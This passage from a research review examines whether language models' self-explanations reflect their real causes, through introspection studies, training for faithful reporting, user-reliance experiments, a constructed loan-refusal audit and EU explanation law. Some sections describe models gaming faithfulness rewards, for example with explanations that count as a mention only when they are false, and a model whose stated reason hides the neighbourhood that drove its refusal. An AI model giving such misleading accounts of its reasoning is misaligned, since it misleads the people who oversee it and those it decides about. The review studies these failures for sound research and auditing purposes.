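Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs from that of Li and colleagues, since they regard the hint task as a narrow version of their own. Their suggestions include that privileged access is fragile and appears only in some settings, and that varied tasks need more training data. Both predictors must first learn how the target generally behaves, which is quick when there is only one type of hint. The model might begin to use private information only after that.

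If self-simulation is the mechanism, the length of the answers is another possible explanation. In Li and colleagues' hint task, the model had to work out a single next token with and without the hint. In CHIVE, it would have to simulate whole responses to two versions of a conversation and judge how often each version would produce the behaviour. Binder and colleagues' models had already failed with long answers, and they had no advantage on "Are you sure?", where the model would have to simulate two replies.

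The two studies may also have used different outside models. Karvonen and colleagues state that both studies used the same two models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Li and colleagues call their second model Llama-3.1-8B, the name they use elsewhere for the version without instruction tuning. A less suitable outside model would make a model's advantage in explaining itself look larger, although Llama also did better than Qwen when Llama was the target of the activation task.

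On this evidence, models can probably use private information about their own short answers and, with training, about some internal states. The evidence is much weaker for the causes of longer responses. This limit matters because people mostly ask for reasons when a response is long or its cause is not obvious.

### Training models to report what influenced them

A model can learn to report the causes of its answers correctly from measurements of its behaviour, as an outsider would, without privileged access. Several groups have tried to train models this way, and the main question is how far the training generalises to situations it did not cover.

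Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used a simple reward. They inserted a word into a question and checked whether the answer changed. In their example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. With "secretly" inserted, the model answers that Jordan wants to take credit. The new explanation earns the reward

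r = 1 if (the explanation mentions the word) ⇔ (the word changed the answer), and r = 0 otherwise

A model that mentioned every insertion would therefore lose the reward whenever the insertion had made no difference. The researchers also balanced the data so that half of the insertions changed the answer. If only 1.4 percent had changed it, as in one of Siegel and colleagues' earlier tests, a model could collect 98.6 percent of the rewards by never mentioning any insertion.

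Training raised the correlation between how much something influenced a model's answer and the model's mention of it from near zero to 0.54 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. The skill carried over to new datasets but hardly at all to a new kind of influence. Llama trained on inserted words reached a correlation of 0.18 when the influence was a user's stated opinion. Qwen showed no transfer, and neither model showed any from user opinions to inserted words. Cheah and colleagues also report correlations of 0.66 and 0.61 for models trained on user opinions, but they give the same two figures for a different training method, so one pair may be a mistake.

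That other method taught models to say yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. They learned to do this fairly well, but their written explanations still left out the words that had influenced their answers. So a model may omit a cause from an ordinary explanation even if it can identify that cause when asked directly.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained models on explanations built from measured influence. For each word w in an input x, they calculated how much the probability of the model's answer ŷ fell when they covered the word:

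I(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x with w covered)

In "I hate waking up early", the most influential word might be "hate". The training then taught the model to name that word, cover it, or replace it so that the answer would change. An explanation passed the test if the corresponding edit changed the answer.

On short social media posts, the larger of two Tulu-2 models passed 25.5 percent of the time after training to name words, up from 14.0 percent. For replacing words, the rate rose from 30.3 to 59.5 percent. Training in one style usually helped with the others. Only the benefit for naming words reliably extended to new tasks, and those gains were small (7 points for judging whether one sentence implies another and 4 for sorting news). In a few cases, training made the explanations worse.

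Hase and Potts (2026) instead used counterfactual simulation training, which rewards chains of thought that help an observer predict the model's answers to changed inputs. Karvonen and colleagues report that this method brought a 35-point improvement with planted cues but only a 2-point improvement with general benchmark questions. A large gain on cues therefore does not reliably predict how much a method helps elsewhere.

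Training on CHIVE's varied edits generalized further. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about which edits would change its behaviour, none of them from standard cue tests. They asked it whether removing a user's opinion would have changed its verdict on a forum post. Before training, it always answered yes. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82 percent of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and in 9 percent of those where it had not. With cues in multiple-choice questions, the rates were 83 and 53 percent, so it still raised many false alarms. On the forum posts, the much larger Qwen3.5-397B almost never raised a false alarm, but it identified only 11 percent of the real influences.

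These are predictions in answer to a yes-or-no question, and the same group's training on full explanations was less successful.

### Reports about a model that has since changed

Training changes the model, so labels that describe its original behaviour may no longer be accurate. Cheah and colleagues identified the influential words only once, in the original model. They warn that some of the apparent improvement in its explanations may have come from the model's decisions drifting towards those labels.

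Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether removing a cue would change their answer. They report in *Introspective Coupling* that the models' self-explanations followed changes in behaviour even though the training labels stayed fixed. GPT-4o had adjusted its self-predictions in a similar way in an experiment by Binder and colleagues. If this holds more widely, slightly outdated labels would do less harm than feared. But GPT-4o's updated predictions were right only about a third of the time, so a developer would still have to test a model's self-predictions after each change to the model.

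To prevent the drift, Karvonen and colleagues penalised Qwen3-8B for departing from its original behaviour in ordinary conversations while they trained it to answer questions about itself. Its behaviour hardly changed, and its predictions were about as accurate as without the penalty. Developers could therefore add this training at the end with little effect on the model that people use.

### When the training target is also the check

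All these training methods depend on measurements from outside the model. Someone has to edit the input, run the model again and record what changed to create the training data, then repeat the measurements on new cases to test whether the training worked. Li and colleagues accept this for their own method, writing that self-descriptions "must always be validated against more rigorous techniques in high-stakes scenarios".

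The second set of measurements loses much of its value if it resembles the first too closely, because a model in training may learn whatever satisfies the test, even where the test is flawed. Cheah and colleagues detect a mention by searching the explanation for forms of the inserted word. The sentence "The word 'secretly' did not affect my decision" would therefore count as a mention, and it would earn the reward exactly when it is false. They also checked for two other tricks. They found no increase in copying from the prompt, but the explanations became shorter, especially when the model mentioned no influence. Similarly, Doi and colleagues covered words both to build the training examples and to score two of their three styles, so a high score partly shows that the model learned to imitate that procedure.

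CHIVE shows how misleading such a check can be. Karvonen and colleagues scored their trained models on whether the models' explanations mentioned the cause that CHIVE had found, and every model improved. They call this evaluation somewhat circular because the same pipeline had produced the training data. The smaller model's explanations did not improve on planted cues, which came from outside that pipeline.

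The same could happen to measures that now work well. Mayne and colleagues suggest using their simulatability gain as a training reward. Their predictors tend to overestimate how often the answer changes, so a model might raise its score by adding "small differences would not alter my view" to every explanation. The measure would then no longer show whether the explanations state the model's real criteria.

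Developers can reduce this danger by reserving a whole type of test, not just some of the examples, for the final check. If a supplier has trained a loan model to mention words whose insertion changes its decisions, the bank should use a different type of test, such as comparing pairs of real applications from different neighbourhoods. The bank should also count how often the model cites the neighbourhood as a reason when changing it doesn't affect the decision, since the explanations of a model that has learned to cite every factor would otherwise seem accurate.

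## Deciding how far to rely on a checked explanation

Most people who read a model's answer don't have time for every check in the previous sections, so they have to choose the ones that matter for their decision. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a person's decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In practice, verifying it has to take less effort than solving the problem alone.

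### Answers that are cheap to verify

The main example is a maze. An AI is asked whether a route leads from the entrance to the exit. If it answers only yes or no, a person has to trust it or solve the maze themselves. If it also draws a route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall. A line that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that a route exists. If the line does cross a wall, the AI's answer could still be right, because another route may exist.

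How much a person can verify from an explanation also depends on the question the AI was asked. Suppose the maze has three exits and the AI names the nearest. A line to that exit doesn't show that the others are farther away. Fok and Weld expect that lines to all three exits would help, though a person would still have to trust that each line was the shortest possible.

They compare the line to a *certificate* in computer science, which is evidence that makes the answer to a hard problem easy to check. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring can take an extremely long time in a large network, but anyone can check a proposed one by looking at each link once.

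Cheap verification can make even a poor AI useful. If a person recognises every correct answer from the AI and solves the other problems alone, then

team accuracy = a + (1 − a)h

Here a is the AI's accuracy and h is the person's. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI that is right 10 percent of the time helps a person who is right 80 percent of the time reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82 percent. Researchers call it *complementary performance* when the team does better than either could alone.

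Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 tasks from 25 papers. They judged that the explanation did not let people verify the answer in 24 of the tasks. Only three of these showed complementary performance, and in those three people also achieved it when they saw just the AI's answer and its confidence. In the other five tasks the explanation did allow verification, and all five showed complementary performance.

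Fok and Weld found this pattern by sorting the studies themselves after the results were public. The five successes involved a maze task and four kinds of question answering, so the type of task may explain part of the difference. Most of the failures also involved highlighted words or lists of important features rather than prose explanations.

### When the true cause matters

Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. A route drawn through a maze proves that the maze has a solution, even if the AI reached its answer another way. The weights of a large linear formula faithfully explain its prediction, but nobody could use them to confirm that the prediction is right.

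They limit this claim to decisions about individual cases and accept that explanations have other uses, such as debugging, auditing and legal compliance. For these uses, an explanation does need to give the true cause of the answer. A developer can't repair a fault without knowing what causes it, and an applicant given a false reason for a refusal will contest the wrong thing.

Even a single decision can depend on what actually caused the AI's answer when nobody can verify that answer in time. A lender, for example, learns only years later whether a borrower will repay a loan. Fok and Weld's table includes lending among the tasks where explanations did not allow people to verify the answer.

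### What explanations do to readers

More recent experiments have tested prose from language models. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often people submitted the same answer as Theta.

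| Shown with the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People often agreed with the wrong answers even without explanations or sources, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources undid most of that reduction.

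Sources helped, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Participants opened a link in about a quarter of the cases where they had any. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link answered correctly 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who didn't. The people who opened links may simply have been more careful, and most of them still got the answer wrong. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found similar habits among users of real systems. ChatGPT's users engaged with references the most, but they hovered over only about 22 percent and clicked on about 12 percent.

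Some readers are less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicts itself. In one of Kim and colleagues' explanations, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People agreed with 69.7 percent of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83.3 percent of those with consistent explanations. Only three explanations contained contradictions, so the gap may partly reflect the questions they answered.

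Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice faults planted in a model's reasoning. Each of 800 people read reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable, then answered whether the reasoning contained an error. They reported an error in 69.0 percent of cases with a contradiction, 66.3 percent with an invented detail, 39.4 percent with a missing step and 15.5 percent with no planted fault. Confident wording cut the odds of reporting an error by about 39 percent compared with neutral wording. Missing steps are a particular concern because self-explanations often leave out the cue that changed the answer. Readers might notice even fewer errors if nobody asked them to look.

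The original text seems to be a better aid for judging an AI's answer than an explanation is. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people judged answers that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30 percent of the answers were wrong. Each person had either the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, or a language model's explanation.

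| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |

The three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but they tended to make different kinds of mistakes. Judging from the figures, people with the explanation accepted about 60 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 26 percent for those with the article and 19 percent for those with the paragraphs. They made up for this by accepting nearly all the right answers, while people with the paragraphs rejected about one in six. A bank or hospital that uses people to catch errors should therefore not judge a checking tool by its users' overall accuracy.

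The instructions may have exaggerated the effect of the explanations. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer, but the researchers had prompted that AI to justify the answer.

### Explanations as arguments to weigh

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, not as reports of how a model reached its answer. In medicine, for example, a model could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. Different models could also supply competing arguments. The proposal comes from an opinion paper, and they did not test it.

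One-sided arguments influence people. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. On average, the ratings rose when people read a language model's argument for an answer and fell when they read one against it, even though people can judge such questions for themselves.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether seeing the case for and against an answer helps people judge it. They gave 125 high-school graduates science and mathematics problems from a difficult Indian entrance exam, along with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Each person was assigned one of five formats and judged eight answers, four of which were wrong.

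| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. By their figures, the summaries also did both, though by less. There were only about 100 judgments of wrong answers in each format, so the drop in the share of wrong answers accepted, from 54.2 to 46.9 percent, could easily be chance, and the format is promising but unproven.

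The same study gives a reason to be wary of plausible explanations. Participants rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83 percent of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards, but for only 56.5 percent of R1's actual reasoning texts.

Herrewijnen and colleagues add the condition to their proposal that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". This seems to conflict with treating explanations as arguments, because an argument can be sound whether or not the model used it. The condition is too strict for a doctor who confirms a diagnosis with a blood test, since the test supports the treatment whatever led the model to suggest it. But it is right for a rejected applicant who repays a debt because the explanation gave her debts as the reason. If the model actually rejected her because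 of her neighbourhood, it will probably reject her again.

### Matching checks to stakes

Fok and Weld suggest that people rely on an AI when it is likely to do better than they would. Someone who is right 60 percent of the time should usually defer to a system that is right 99.999 percent of the time, even though it will occasionally be wrong. To apply this rule, a person needs to know how accurate the system is on similar questions.

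People don't reliably learn how far to rely on a model just by using it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed reasoning questions with models that argued for an assigned answer. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation followed a consistently helpful model 67 percent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 percent. Without that feedback, participants followed the helpful model 38 percent of the time and the wrong one 48 percent. An organisation that wants its staff to rely on a model appropriately therefore has to show them whether the model's past answers were correct.

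A simple rule can help to decide whether a check is worth making. Let p be the probability that a claim is false, d the probability that the check would reveal this, L the loss from acting on the false claim, and c the cost of the check. The check pays for itself if

p × d × L > c

Suppose 10 percent of stated causes are false, a test detects 80 percent of these, and acting on a false cause costs €5,000. The test then saves an average of €400 per cause tested. If the loss is only €5, it saves 40 cents. The loss should include harm to everyone affected, because wrongly refusing a loan may harm the applicant far more than the bank.

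| Use of the answer | What has to be right | Reasonable checks |
|---|---|---|
| A choice that is easy to reverse, such as a recipe | The answer, roughly | A quick reading, perhaps one source |
| One serious decision, such as a treatment | The answer | Facts against original sources, and the argument |
| A refusal that someone may contest | The answer and its stated cause | The same checks, plus repeated runs with changed inputs |
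| Automatic decisions about many people | The causes across all cases | Regular tests on samples, complete logs and monitoring |

Herrewijnen and colleagues also accept that people may leave low-stakes judgments to a model. For fully automated, high-stakes decisions, they think self-explanations are not enough without monitoring and stronger guarantees of reliability.

Checking selectively saves effort but gives less protection. *PA-User* (2026) simulated a user with limited time, who checked 34.5 percent of items, and one with unlimited time, who checked 70.2 percent. On high-stakes subjects, selective checking reduced the rate of regretted decisions by 29 percent, to 0.122, while checking with unlimited time reduced it to 0.051. The paper reports that selective checking achieved 94 percent of the possible benefit, but these rates imply only about 41 percent. Because the users were simulated,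 the results show the trade-off but don't measure its size for real people.

### A record of one loan refusal

A single verdict such as "explanation verified" hides which claims somebody tested. A useful record lists each claim with the method, the result and what remains untested. The following case is constructed. A bank's model refuses a loan and returns this explanation:

> The applicant pays €1,350 a month on debts from an income of €3,000. That is 45 percent, and bank policy requires refusal above 40 percent. I consulted the credit register before deciding. The ratio was the deciding factor, and her neighbourhood played no part.

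The bank runs the original application 30 times, and the model refuses it 29 times. It also runs each changed version 30 times.

| Claim | Method | Result | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts of €1,350, income of €3,000 | Comparison with bank statements and payslips | Passed | Whether the documents are genuine |
| The policy requires refusal above 40 percent | Reading the policy in force that day | Passed | Whether the model used the policy |
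| The model consulted the register first | Log kept by the surrounding software | Passed: query at 10:02, decision at 10:03 | Whether the query affected the decision |
| The policy requires refusal here | A program calculates 1,350 / 3,000 and applies the rule | Passed | Whether an exception applies |
| The debt ratio decided the refusal | Debts reduced until the ratio is 30 percent | Failed: 27 refusals in 30 runs | Ratios below 30 percent |
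| The neighbourhood played no part | Only the address changed | Failed: 6 refusals in 30 runs | Why the neighbourhood matters |

The first four methods come from "Checking stated facts, cited sources and reported actions" and "Checking the argument by running it or proving it", and the last two from "Testing stated causes by changing the input". The controls, which were harmless rewordings of the application, produced 28 to 30 refusals in 30 runs.

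Reducing the debts lowered the refusal rate by 7 percentage points, with a standard error of 6, so the change could be due to chance. Changing the address lowered it by 77 points, with a standard error of 8. The debt ratio was not enough to cause a refusal on its own, since the model usually approved the loan at the new address with the same debts.

Four of the six claims passed, but an average score of 67 percent would be misleading because it wouldn't show which two claims failed, and those matter most to the applicant. To make the tests repeatable, the record also needs the date, the model version, the exact edits and the threshold for failure. The bank should choose that threshold before running any tests.

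The bank's policy supports the refusal, but the model did not apply that policy. At the other address, it approved 24 of 30 applications that the policy would have refused. The bank should decide this application again without the model, then check earlier decisions for the same fault. Although most of the model's explanation is true, the bank should not send it to the applicant.

### What the law asks

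European law already requires some companies to explain automated decisions. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. Her case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), concerns her right under EU data protection law to meaningful information about the logic involved. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

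*Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*, by the intellectual property firm Inventa, describes the dispute as being about the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the customer's data. A plausible reason that the system did not use would hardly fit that description. A company also can't refuse to explain simply by calling its method a trade secret. According to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025), it must disclose the claimed secret to a court or supervisory authority for assessment.

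Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the organisation that uses a high-risk AI system. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 86* page.

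Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the date from which the Act generally applies under the amended *Article 113*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the EU's Official Journal in July 2026, postponed parts of the Act, but not Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. However, the Chapter III rules that classify systems as high-risk apply to stand-alone systems only from 2 December 2027. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, as the industry body Leaseurope points out. It is therefore unclear how much a refused borrower can demand under Article 86 before then, but the data protection right in the Austrian case already applies to automated credit decisions.
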